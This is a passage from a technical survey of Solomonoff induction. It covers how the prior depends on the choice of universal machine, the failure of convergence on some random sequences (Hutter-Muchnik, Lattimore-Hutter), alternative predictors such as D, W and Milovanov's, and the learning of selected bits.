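If some machines were demonstrably more natural than others, the constants would have definite values. Hutter called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. He wrote that a solution would remove one of the two main criticisms of algorithmic information theory. His moderate proposal was to list desirable properties and show that some machine has all of them. A more ambitious goal would be to find a single best machine.

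Müller tried to remove the choice by averaging over all universal machines, with more weight on the natural ones. His starting point was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. U_bad can simulate U_nice after one bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to simulate U_bad, because the translator has to contain s.

This suggests a random walk from machine to machine. The walk starts at any universal machine, and each step feeds the current machine one random bit. The machine's behaviour on the rest of its input defines a new machine, and the walk moves there. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. Müller hoped that the walk would have a stationary distribution, meaning that in the long run it would be at each machine with a fixed probability, wherever it started. These probabilities would then be the weights.

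He proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs an endless chain of machines C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on. C_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into C_(i+1). Each C_i is universal because i zeros lead back to the ordinary machine. But the walk leaves the chain at C_i only with probability 2^(−i), so the probability that it climbs for ever is at least

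1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

The chain may never return to its starting machine, so the long-run probability of every machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

A stationary distribution does exist on some smaller sets of machines, such as a set in which every machine resets to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in the input. But the distribution then depends on the word and on the fixed machine.

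Müller argues that some arbitrariness of this kind is unavoidable. Applying any computable one-to-one renaming of strings to every machine's output doesn't change how the machines simulate one another, so a method based only on simulation gives no reason to prefer the original machines or the renamed ones. In physics, a renaming can be a change in how a system is described. For example, a description of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and neither order is the correct one. For sequences, one renaming flips every symbol after the millionth, which exchanges an endless run of zeros with a million zeros followed by endless ones, as in Goodman's puzzle.

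Müller concludes from this that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. His theorems cover only the random walk, and the wider conclusion depends on the symmetry argument. To escape that argument by forbidding renamings that take many bits to describe, one would already need a natural machine, because the length of a description depends on the machine.

Averaging over universal machines with freely chosen weights does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because the starting weights are themselves arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that a mixture over the priors of all universal machines is also a Solomonoff prior, so the average is the prior of another universal machine. The average can, however, learn from a dataset of separate sequences by shifting weight towards the machines that predicted them well. The excess error per sequence then tends to zero as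 the dataset grows. For example, an excess of 1,000 bits spread over 10,000 sequences is 0.1 bits per sequence.

### Does enough data make the choice irrelevant?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. If the source is computable, predictors based on any two universal machines converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. *Realism about the external world* (2026) turns this into a rule that a theory built on such priors predicts only what holds for every universal machine.

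This rule allows few predictions about finite data. For any string x and any next symbol a, there is a machine like U_bad that prints x followed by a whenever its input starts with 0, so its prior assigns probability at least 1/2 to a after x. The predictions the rule does allow concern limits and totals. Even in the limit, the predictors can disagree. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other, although a computable source produces such sequences with probability zero. An agent that acts on a bad prior may never collect the data that would correct it.

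Neth grants the defenders' convergence claim for the sake of argument, but objects that it conflicts with another of their standard replies. Because no algorithm can compute M, defenders say that people and machines can use computable approximations to it. Neth argues that these approximations need not converge to each other.

Let p and p′ be two computable probability measures used in place of M. By Putnam's diagonal argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and p may give positive probability to the sequence that gets probability zero under p′. Blackwell and Dubins proved that two measures merge if they agree on which events have probability zero. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that when some event has positive probability under p but zero under p′, p gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two measures towards maximal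 disagreement.

Suppose p′ treats the data as fair coin tosses, and p is an even mixture of the fair coin and a source that emits only zeros. After ten zeros, p gives another zero a probability of more than 0.999, while p′ still gives it 1/2. As more zeros arrive, the probability p gives to their continuing for ever approaches 1, while p′ still gives it zero. Neither measure is a serious approximation to M, but every computable measure similarly fails to predict some pattern that another computable measure predicts well. Allowing more computing time at each step does not remove this limitation if an algorithm decides how much time to allow, because the whole procedure is still one computable predictor.

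One could accept only approximations that share the same blind spots, and these would merge. Neth answers that they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas M was meant to assume nothing beyond computability. The restriction may still be worthwhile. For example, an algorithm can compute a mixture over all sources whose forecasts a program can calculate in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the history. Any two such mixtures with positive weights merge, whichever machine supplied the weights, but they assume that the source's forecasts can be calculated in polynomial time.

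Neth also considers an agent who adopts M itself as a prior and uses approximations only for calculation. He grants that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts it is possible, because plausibly a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. Li and Teng's result adds a practical difficulty: even a tiny gap between the ideal mixture and its approximation can cause an enormous error on one complicated source.

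### Is the prior a preference for simplicity?

If no machine is privileged, it is less clear that M favours simple hypotheses in any objective sense. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg examines an argument meant to justify Occam's razor. The argument is that M gives more weight to simpler explanations and converges to the truth whenever the source is computable, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

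Sterkenburg restates the argument in terms of mixtures and finds that it justifies nothing. A Bayesian mixture converges to every source in its class as long as all the weights are positive, regardless of which are larger. Its reliability therefore comes from the choice of class. In his view, the apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption that the data have an effective (roughly, computable) source. *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) adds that equating simplicity with compressibility is itself problematic.

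The choice of weights is partly constrained. Lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most 1 must satisfy w_i ≤ C · 2^(−K(i)) for some constant C, so no permitted weighting can favour complex hypotheses throughout the list. But C can be arbitrarily large, so the weights of any finite set of hypotheses can come in any order, and people only ever compare finitely many hypotheses.

*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) weakens the link with program length further. It shows that any computable measure that gives each single infinite sequence probability zero can replace the fair coin flips in the definition of M without changing the resulting class of priors. The class can therefore be defined without the rule that each extra bit halves a program's probability. For example, with a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, an input of ten ones has probability of about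 0.35 and an input of a single 0 has probability 0.1, so shorter programs are not always more probable.

A result from September 2026 separates a part of simplicity that depends on the machine from a part that does not. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, study n independent observations and a family of models with continuous parameters, such as coins of every possible bias. For each suitable family they construct a single machine that picks a parameter at random, refines it a few binary digits at a time, and emits observations from the corresponding distribution. Its output distribution stays within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the probability that a Bayesian using that family would give to the data. Dominance then gives

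−ln M(data) ≤ loss of the best parameter + λ ln n + remainder,

where the remainder does not grow with n, apart from random fluctuations.

The remainder includes ln 2 times the length of the machine's description, so it changes with the universal machine, but the *learning coefficient* λ does not. The prior probability of parameters whose expected loss is within t of the minimum shrinks roughly like t^λ as t approaches zero, so a smaller λ means that more of the parameter space is nearly as good as the best point. In regular models λ is half the number of parameters. With 200 parameters, λ ln n exceeds the 1,000 ln 2 that a 1,000-bit translator adds once there are more than 1,024 observations. With one parameter, this takes more than 2^2000 observations.

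The formula is only an upper bound. If the source is computable, M's expected extra loss over the truth is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant for any n, so λ ln n eventually overstates it. The learning coefficient matters before that point, as long as estimating the parameters from data takes fewer bits than writing them out exactly. Which families of models have short descriptions still depends on the machine.

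## Does it converge on every random sequence?

Li and Vitányi's textbook claimed that M's predictions converge to μ's on every μ-random sequence. This seemed natural because a sequence is μ-random exactly when M/μ stays bounded along it, which means no effective betting strategy can win unlimited money against μ there. A lasting disagreement between M's forecasts and μ's seems to offer a way to win money.

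In 1987 Vladimir Vovk strengthened the expectation by proving that if a sequence is random for two computable measures P and Q, their forecasts along it converge to each other. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov 2020) gives a short proof. Let R be the measure whose forecast at each step is the average of P's and Q's. R is computable, so along the sequence its probability can exceed P's or Q's by at most a constant factor. But if P and Q give the next symbol probabilities p and q, R gives it (p + q)/2, which is larger than √(pq) unless p = q. Each gap of 0.1 between p and q raises R's probability by at least 0.125% relative to the geometric mean of P's and Q's. Infinitely many such gaps would make this ratio unbounded, so there can only be finitely many.

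Every sequence is random for M, since M/M = 1. If M were a computable measure, Vovk's theorem would give convergence on every μ-random sequence. But M's forecasts are only limit-computable, so the averaged forecaster R need not be lower semicomputable, and dominance does not apply to it.

Vovk's theorem therefore could not fill the gap that Hutter found in 2003 in the textbook proof. The proof inferred, without justification, that M/μ has a limit because it is bounded. The textbook also claimed the converse, that M's forecasts converge only on μ-random sequences, without proving it.

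Hutter also showed that a proof of convergence could not rest on dominance alone. Suppose we replace M in the definition of randomness by an even mixture ξ of two coins, which land on 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4. Both coins give the same probability to every stretch of even length in the sequence 010101…, so the ratio ξ/μ stays bounded whichever coin is μ, and the sequence counts as random for both. Yet ξ does not converge to μ, because after every even number of symbols ξ predicts a 1 with probability 1/2, while μ predicts it with probability 1/4 or 3/4. If a fair coin were added to the mixture, the sequence would no longer count as random, because ξ/μ would grow by about a third with every two symbols. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves that convergence on every random sequence fails when the class of coins has gaps between the biases and holds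 when the biases are dense. M is a mixture over a far richer class, so the example did not settle whether M converges on every random sequence.

### The leftmost random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik found a counterexample in 2004. Its source μ is a fair coin, so every string of n symbols has probability 2^(−n). An infinite sequence can be read as the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. A string of n symbols corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−n), and tossing the coin forever picks a number uniformly at random.

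They build a sequence α one symbol at a time. Let h be the string of the first n − 1 symbols. The next symbol is 0 if M(h0) ≤ 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. This rule keeps M at or below 2^(−n) on the first n symbols of α, for every n. That is immediate when the next symbol is 0. When it is 1, M(h0) is above 2^(−n) and M(h) is at most 2^(−(n−1)), which leaves at most 2^(−n) for M(h1). So M/μ never exceeds 1 along α, which makes α random. It is the leftmost sequence with this bound.

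No algorithm can compute α, but one can approximate it from the left. The estimates of M only rise, so a 0 in the current estimate of α may later have to become a 1, which moves the estimate to the right, but the estimate never has to move left.

Now let ν be the uniform measure restricted to the sequences below α, so that ν(x) is the length of the part of x's interval to the left of α. Because the estimates of α only increase, so do the estimates of ν. This makes ν a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is in Levin's list. Wherever α has a 0, the whole interval of h1 lies to the right of α, so ν(h1) = 0 and ν predicts the 0 with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

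The ratio ν(h)/μ(h) is the fraction r of h's interval that lies to the left of α, and the binary expansion of r is simply the rest of α. Each step doubles r and subtracts 1 if the symbol was a 1. Here is how it might go from a point where r is 0.42:

| r = ν/μ | Next symbol of α | ν's probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.68 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 0.69 |
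| 0.44 | 0 | 1 |

The ratio stays between 0 and 1 but never settles, which is exactly the behaviour that the textbook proof had overlooked.

On its own ν is not universal, since it gives probability zero to everything to the right of α. Hutter and Muchnik therefore mix it with M:

M′ = (8/9) ν + (1/9) M.

M′ is lower semicomputable, and it dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure because M does. Consider a step n at which α has a 0 followed by a 1. All of ν(h) goes to h0, so ν(h0) = ν(h). The 1 that follows means that the left half of h0's interval lies entirely below α, so ν(h) is at least 2^(−(n+1)). M(h) is at most 2^(−(n−1)), which is at most four times ν(h). Therefore

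M′(0 | h) ≥ 8ν(h) / (8ν(h) + M(h)) ≥ 8/(8 + 4) = 2/3.

In a random sequence of coin tosses, 01 begins at a quarter of all positions. So at about one step in four, M′ gives a probability of at least 2/3 where the true probability is 1/2, and this continues for ever. Each of these steps adds at least 1/36 to the sum of squared errors, so the sum grows by at least about 7 for every thousand symbols. It is therefore infinite on α, although its average over all sequences of coin tosses is finite.

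This calculation requires a weight above 4/5 on ν. A second proof in the same paper works with any positive weight on the added semimeasure, but it does not identify which prior fails. It uses a semimeasure q whose ratio to μ keeps jumping between 1/2 and 1 along α. If M's forecasts converge to 1/2 along α, the changes in M/μ from one step to the next shrink to zero. Adding any positive multiple of q to M then gives a prior whose ratio to μ keeps jumping, so its forecasts cannot also converge to 1/2. At least one of the two priors therefore fails on α. If some universal prior did converge on every random sequence, another one arbitrarily close to it would not.

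α is not an especially exotic sequence. In Milovanov's retelling, Chaitin's number, the probability that a universal machine halts on random input, can take its place. An algorithm can approximate such numbers in the limit, and this seems to be essential, since every universal prior converges on sequences that are random even relative to an oracle for the halting problem.

The converse half of the textbook claim, that a sequence is μ-random if the forecasts converge on it, is also false. Hutter and Muchnik proved that for every universal prior there is a computable source μ and a sequence that is not μ-random on which the ratio of the prior's forecasts to μ's still tends to 1.

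### Does a better machine avoid the failure?

M′ is an unusual prior, with 8/9 of its weight on a hypothesis chosen to make convergence fail. If another prior had converged on every random sequence, that would have been a reason to prefer its universal machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture Σ w_i ν_i does so. Whatever the weights and the order of the list, there is a random sequence of coin tosses along which the mixture's probability for the actual next symbol does not converge to 1/2.

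The argument begins with an easier theorem about the two forecasts together. The sequence α is built from the mixture M as before, and ν* is a semimeasure that copies M, except that it gives zero to h1 and all its continuations wherever M(h0) ≤ 2^(−n). Along α, ν* always equals M, so its posterior weight stays at its prior weight w. At every 0 in α, ν* gives no probability to a 1 and does not transfer the missing amount to the 0. M's two forecasts then sum to at most 1 − w·M(1 | h). If both tended to 1/2, their sum would tend to 1, but this bound would keep it near 1 − w/2 or lower at every 0. So at least one of the forecasts fails to converge to 1/2.

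This argument depends on M's missing probability and could apply only to the symbol that does not occur. The proof for the symbol that does occur is much harder. Lattimore and Hutter assume that M's forecasts along α converge to 1/2 and show that α would then be compressible, which is impossible for a random sequence.

They again use ν, the uniform measure below α, which gives every 1 in α a probability below 1/2 and the last 1 of each run of ones a probability below 1/3. They remove half of ν's share from M. The result, M̄, is still a universal mixture, but it contains less of the component that gives ones too little probability. Its forecasts for the ones in α are therefore at least 1/2 in the limit and exceed 1/2 by a fixed margin at the end of each run, so M̄/μ increases by at least a fixed factor when a run ends.

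One can then choose a threshold that M̄/μ crosses just as the run ends, for a non-vanishing share of the runs. An algorithm can detect the crossing by approximating M̄ from below, and can detect that a run continues because M(h0) then exceeds 2^(−n). So a description of α can omit the zeros that follow these runs, apart from a list of exceptions so sparse that it adds almost no bits per symbol. In the proof, a 1 replaces each omitted zero, which makes ones more frequent than zeros in the coded sequence. If the share of ones rose to 60%, for example, a million symbols would fit into about 971,000 bits.

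Lattimore and Hutter proved in the journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), that the normalised mixture M_norm also fails to converge on some random sequence. Its failures are frequent too. For some ε > 0, the steps with an error above ε have positive upper density, meaning that their share of all steps so far exceeds some fixed positive level infinitely often.

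The theorem covers every universal mixture. It therefore covers every prior that comes from coin flips on a universal monotone machine, since Wood and colleagues showed that the two classes are the same. It does not cover dominant semimeasures outside this class, because the proof subtracts part of ν from M and requires the remainder to be a semimeasure. This works for a mixture because ν is one of its terms. A prior that is merely dominant is at least a constant times ν on every string, but the remainder may violate the semimeasure inequality.

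It is still an open question whether any dominant semimeasure converges on every random sequence. Wood and colleagues gave an example of a dominant semimeasure that is not a mixture, but it doesn't help answer the question, because after the first symbol it makes the same forecasts as the dominant semimeasure they started from. Hutter and Muchnik expected a converging semimeasure, if one exists, to have interesting additional structure.

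### Sources other than the fair coin

Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended parts of both results to any computable source whose probability for each next symbol always lies between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. For each such source, some universal prior fails to converge on a random sequence, and every universal mixture has a random sequence on which the pair of forecasts does not converge to the pair of true probabilities. Saarinen could not extend the harder theorem, about the symbol that actually occurs, to these sources and left the question open.

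The calculation with M′ carries over, except that the upper bound on M(h) changes from 4ν(h), for the fair coin, to ν(h)/ε². (Saarinen's explicit choice of weights uses a bound on this factor in the wrong direction, but a small enough weight on M fixes this.) With ε = 0.1, ν must have about 99.9% of the weight to keep the forecast outside the range of possible true values.

Some restriction on the source has to stay, although Saarinen suggests removing it altogether. This is because if a source emits one computable sequence with certainty, that sequence is its only random one, and M converges on it.

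The thesis also discusses how much the failure matters in practice, and compares α to data chosen by an adversary who knows the predictor. The comparison is apt because the construction of α uses M at every step, and a fair coin produces this particular sequence with probability zero. The failure counts against M as a complete account of learning from typical data, but it gives no reason to expect trouble with data not tailored to M.

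### Mixing only the measures

If semimeasures like ν cause the trouble, one remedy is to exclude them. Hutter and Muchnik define D as a mixture of all computable measures. The i-th entry in Levin's list gets weight i^(−6)·2^(−i) if it is a measure and is left out otherwise. For every computable measure μ, D's forecasts converge to μ's on every μ-random sequence.

The proof needs a way to turn a bound on an average into a bound on a single sequence. Suppose that F is a non-negative, lower semicomputable quantity, such as a total error, whose average under μ is at most ε. Then F/ε is the payoff of a bet that is no better than fair if μ is true. If describing the bet takes K bits, the blend of bets in M includes it with a weight of about 2^(−K). Along a sequence with randomness deficiency d, M/μ never exceeds 2^d. Therefore

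F ≤ constant · ε · 2^(K + d)

on that sequence. M's own total error does not qualify as F, because an algorithm cannot approximate it from below.

D's total error does not qualify either, since no algorithm can pick out the measures from the list. Hutter and Muchnik get around this with the finite mixtures δ_k, which contain only the measures among the first k entries. Each δ_k is computable, because a program can include a table of k bits that marks which entries are measures. It doesn't matter that nobody may know how to fill in the table. If μ is entry number k₀, the sum of Hellinger distances between δ_k₀ and μ along the sequence is at most

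2 ln 2 · d + 3k₀ + constant.

Going from δ_(k−1) to δ_k adds at most one measure, with weight k^(−6)·2^(−k). The k-bit table costs a factor of 2^k in the bound, which the weight cancels, and the price of describing k itself leaves a term of order k^(−4). These terms have a finite sum over k. The total distance between δ_k₀ and D is therefore at most

constant · k₀^7 · 2^(k₀ + d).

With k₀ = 20 and d = 3, the first bound is about 64 plus a constant, and the second is about 10^16 times a constant. The second bound is exponential in the randomness deficiency. It is double exponential in the complexity of μ, because the index of a source with a complexity of 100 bits is typically around 2^100.

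These bounds concern differences between forecasts. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether the ratio D/μ of the forecasts for the actual next symbol also tends to 1. The distinction matters for rare events. Suppose μ emits a 1 at step t with probability 1/t, so that 1s keep occurring for ever. If a forecaster assigned probability 2/t to a 1 at each step where a 1 occurred, the difference between the forecasts at those steps would tend to 0, but its forecast would always be twice the true probability.

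The lemmas in their paper seem to be enough to answer the question. Their bound on the expected Hellinger sum also covers the sum over time of (√ρ_k − 1)², where ρ_k is the ratio of δ_k's forecast for the actual symbol to δ_(k−1)'s. On a single random sequence this sum is again at most a constant times k^(−4). So √ρ_k always stays within a constant times k^(−2) of 1, and for each k it tends to 1 over time. The ratio of D's forecast to δ_k₀'s is the product of the ratios ρ_k for all k above k₀. Because the terms k^(−2) have a finite sum, this product also tends to 1. By the same lemma, the ratio of δ_k₀'s forecast to μ's tends to 1, so D/μ does too.

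### A converging prior that can be approximated from below

D is harder to approximate than M. Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that it is not even limit-computable. Their second predictor, W, is lower semicomputable, like M, but to make it so they had to include some non-measures again, though only ones that become zero on long enough strings.

A *quasimeasure* is either a measure or a function that is zero on strings longer than some length n and behaves like a measure on the rest, except that its total may be as low as 1 − 1/n. An algorithm can turn every semimeasure in Levin's list into a quasimeasure by holding back its probabilities for strings of length n until their estimated total exceeds 1 − 1/n. A measure passes this check at every length. A semimeasure that loses probability fails it at some length, and the resulting quasimeasure is zero from that length on. W mixes the resulting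 quasimeasures with the same weights as D.

Along any μ-random sequence, the entries that are not measures drop out one after another, so W/D tends to 1, and W's forecasts converge to D's and therefore to μ's. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish any rate at which W converges to D. Hutter called the rate at which W converges to μ the major problem left open here.

A rate for W is hard to prove partly because no computable function of k bounds the length by which all the false candidates among the first k have dropped out. If one did, an algorithm could enumerate exactly the measures by listing each candidate that still had positive probability beyond its bound, and no such enumeration exists. W could still have a rate, since late candidates also have tiny weights, but any proof would have to handle false candidates that remain for incomputably long.

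W gives up universality to gain convergence. It dominates every computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem still applies to it, but it does not dominate M. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence on which D(x) is at most n·2^(−√n) times M(x) after n symbols, which is a factor of about 10^(−26) at n = 10,000. That sequence is not random for any computable measure, so the loss doesn't matter if the source is computable. Even for a computable source, though, the weights loosen the bound on the expected total error, which grows in proportion to the index k₀ for D and W but only to its logarithm for M.

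### Choosing one explanation instead of mixing

Milovanov's predictor doesn't mix at all. After seeing x, it selects the computable measure Q with the smallest value of

3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x)

and uses Q's forecast for the next symbol. K(Q) − log₂ Q(x) is the length of a description of x in two parts, a program for Q and then a code for x based on Q. The remaining 2K(Q) is an extra penalty on complicated measures. Without it, a measure that simply has x written into it could do about as well as the truth. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, such a measure costs about 1,000 bits in K(Q) and nothing in −log₂ Q(x), while the fair coin costs a few bits in K(Q) and 1,000 in the other term. With the penalty, the totals are about 3,000 and a little over 1,000.

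To prove convergence, let P be the true source and let the sequence be random for P. The penalty excludes all measures that are much more complicated than P, so only finitely many candidates can ever be selected. If the sequence is not random for one of these candidates, its code for x exceeds P's by a length that grows without bound, so it is eventually never selected again. The sequence is random for all the others, so their forecasts converge to P's by Vovk's theorem.

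Counting the candidate measures bounds the errors. A winning Q satisfies 2K(Q) ≤ 3K(P) + d + O(1), where d is the randomness deficiency, so at most about 2^((3K(P) + d)/2) measures can win. Each contributes squared errors of order K(P) + d. Averaging over all sequences gives an expected total of O(K(P)·2^(1.5K(P))).

The table compares the orders of these bounds for a source with complexity K and index k in Levin's list.

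| Predictor | Converges on every random sequence? | Expected total error | Total error on one random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (any universal mixture) | No | K | Can be infinite |
| D | Yes | k | k^7 · 2^(k + d) |
| W | Yes | k | No bound known |
| Milovanov's predictor | Yes | K · 2^(1.5K) | (K + d) · 2^((3K + d)/2) |

For a 100-bit source, Milovanov's bound on the expected total is of order 100 × 2^150, against about 35 for M. The bound may be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every measure simple enough to become the best explanation does so at some point. Milovanov does not know of any random sequence on which exponentially many measures each become the best explanation at some point. He asks whether the number of measures that do so is always at most a polynomial in K(P) + d. If it is, the error bounds for a single random sequence would be polynomial too.

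Even a computable predictor is enough for a narrower class of sources and a weaker goal. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs one that attains the lowest possible long-run error rate on every random sequence from a computable source that is stationary and ergodic. The statistics of such a source stay the same over time and show up in every typical run.

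## Can it learn from data that no computable process generates?

The convergence theorem does not cover a source that no program can simulate, because M need not dominate it. The data may still contain a pattern that a very short program can describe. In an example Hutter posed in 2009, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, as in 00 11 11 00 11 00.

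Classification problems have the same form. A program that learns to read handwriting receives an image, guesses the character and is then given the answer, so its data alternate between images and labels. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that a fairly simple rule probably links each label to its image, while the images may follow no computable distribution. Even when the inputs do have a computable source, Solomonoff's bound may be useless, because it grows with the complexity of the inputs as well as the labels. A program that distinguishes colour films from black-and-white ones could be short, but any realistic distribution over films would be enormously complicated.

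Levin's list includes the hypothesis that the odd bits are coin tosses and the even bits copy them, but this alone does not show that M learns to predict the copies, because a rival hypothesis may gain more on the odd bits than it loses on the even ones. Consider an equal mixture of two hypotheses. Under A, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are coin tosses. Under B, the odd bits are always 0 and the even bits are coin tosses. On an endless run of zeros, each hypothesis loses half its probability every two steps. Just before an even bit, A has already been halved for the current pair of bits and B has not, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The mixture therefore gives the next 0 a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 at every even step for ever, although A predicts all the even bits correctly. M does learn to predict this sequence, because it also contains the hypothesis that every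 bit is 0. If the odd bits are incomputable, this reasoning does not apply, because no hypothesis in the list predicts the whole sequence.

### The normalised prior learns the pattern

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that M_norm nevertheless learns every pattern of this kind. Let f be a computable rule that takes the history as input and either predicts the next bit or abstains. The rule must be *total*, meaning that its program halts on every history. If f makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are right, then M_norm's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

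The proof compares M with its discrete counterpart m. The value m(x) is the probability that a random self-delimiting program prints exactly x and halts, while M(x) also includes programs that print more after x. Up to a constant factor, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)).

A string is a "first break" if its last bit is the first to contradict f. No first break is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under M sum to at most 1. Because f is total, an algorithm can recognise the first breaks and approximate these probabilities from below. Any list of numbers with these two properties is at most a constant factor larger than m, so there is a constant C such that M(y) ≤ C · m(y) for every first break y. In effect, programs that contradict f behave like self-delimiting programs, because their output up to the break has a definite end.

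Now let h be the history at a step where f predicts, a the right bit and b the wrong one. The string hb is a first break, and K(ha) and K(hb) differ by at most a constant, since a short program can flip the last bit. Therefore

M_norm(b | h) = M(hb) / (M(ha) + M(hb)) ≤ C′ · m(ha) / M(ha).

It remains to show that m/M tends to zero along every infinite sequence. This is easy to see for an endless run of zeros, where M stays above a positive constant and m falls like 2^(−K(n)). For the general case, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane relied on an unpublished result that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had shared with them privately. Bruno Bauwens and German Kuznetsov could not find a public version, and their November 2026 paper, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, supplies one.

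A simplified form of their argument builds a semimeasure B from rising estimates of m. For a fixed number C = 2^k, a string x has a shortfall if the current estimate of m(x) exceeds B(x)/C. Whenever C strings with shortfalls lie on one path, the construction raises B along the path, up to the longest of them, by the smallest amount δ that eliminates one of the shortfalls. This reduces the shortfall by δ/C at each of the C strings, so the total shortfall drops by δ. Since the values of m sum to at most 1, so do the raises, and B is a semimeasure.

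By construction, fewer than 2^k initial segments of any sequence have m/B above 2^(−k). Describing B requires only the number k, so M is at least a constant times B/k². Therefore m/M is at most a constant times k²/2^k, with fewer than 2^k exceptions. This holds for every k, so m/M tends to zero.

### The plain prior can fail

The same theorem is false for M without normalisation. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane first look for strings after which M assigns almost no probability to either next bit. For a given n, their construction starts with the empty string z and runs the approximation of M. Whenever the estimate for z0 or z1 rises above 2^(−n), it extends z by the other bit. Each extension leaves behind a branch with probability greater than 2^(−n), so there are at most 2^n extensions. After the last one, M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2^(1−n).

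But z itself is not improbable. A program that knows n can carry out this procedure and print z as it goes, although it never finds out that z is complete. So M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), and

M(0 | z) + M(1 | z) ≤ constant · 2^(1 − n + K(n)).

K(n) is at most about 2 log₂ n, so the right side tends to zero as n grows. For n = 100, it is around 2^(−86) times the constant. We can join such strings into one infinite sequence, choosing each n large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings. Along this sequence, M(0 | h) + M(1 | h) comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

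The last step is to double every bit. Adding a fixed number of bits to any program that prints the original sequence up to some point and then stops printing gives a program that prints the doubled sequence and stops just before a copy. At infinitely many copies, M therefore leaves at least a fixed share of its probability unassigned, so the probability it gives the correct bit stays at least that far below 1.

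Normalising does not change the ratio between the two forecasts, so the wrong bit's probability still becomes negligible relative to the right bit's. Someone who always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M will, from some point on, get every copy right. M's only error here is assigning too much probability to the sequence ending, and how an agent should treat that probability is a separate problem. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that the failure occurs for some dominant semimeasures but not for all, so it may depend on the version of M.

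Before 2011, results about prediction generally did not depend on normalisation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, found another case where it matters. When the data come from a computable sequence that contains no counterexample, belief that all ravens are black drops infinitely often under M but only finitely often under M_norm.

### How large the total error can be

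Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open whether M_norm's total error on the predicted bits is at most of the order of K(f), whether the theorem extends to rules f that are only partially computable, and whether it extends to patterns that are themselves random.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the total error has no such bound, because even for copied bits, some choice of the odd bits makes it infinite. The sum over the first N bits grows slowly. It is at least of the order of log N / log log N for infinitely many N, and it never exceeds the order of (log N)² (log log N)².

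The reason is that M has to assign probability before it is clear where the errors will arise. A small game illustrates this. Alice places weights totalling at most 1 on strings. Bob distributes one unit of probability over the strings and can increase a string's share but never reduce it. He wants the ratios of weight to probability to sum to at most 1 along every path. He could do this if he knew all the weights in advance.

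Suppose Alice starts by putting weight 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob's share for 00 can't exceed his share for 0, so he must give 0 at least 1/2 or he loses at once. If he gives 0 more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, so Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there and wins. If he gives 0 exactly 1/2, he must pass all of it on to 00, and Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can later raise 0 to at most 1 and 01 to at most 1/2, so the sum along that path is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. In the theorem, Alice's weights stand for the probability that M gives to wrong copies, and an adversary picks the odd bits that lead down the bad path.

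If each error is raised to the same power above 1, such as squared, the sum is always finite. But for a pattern with a k-bit program, the bound on the sum of squared errors is of the order of k⁴ · 2^(2k). Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

For classifiers that run within some fixed computable time limit, they proved that the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most of the order of k³ (log k)⁴. Their proof groups the candidate classifiers by majority vote. Each time the true classifier differs from the majority of those remaining, at least half of the candidates drop out, so with fewer than 2^k candidates this happens fewer than k times. For k = 100, the bound for general patterns is about 10^68 and the bound for classifiers is about 2 × 10^9, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

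M has difficulty because it must predict the inputs as well as the labels. If we know in advance which bits are labels, we can do far better by mixing over programs that read the inputs and print only the labels. A classifier f with K(f) = 100 has a weight of about 2^(−100) in this mixture and gives probability 1 to every correct label, so the mixture's total error is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69, plus a constant.

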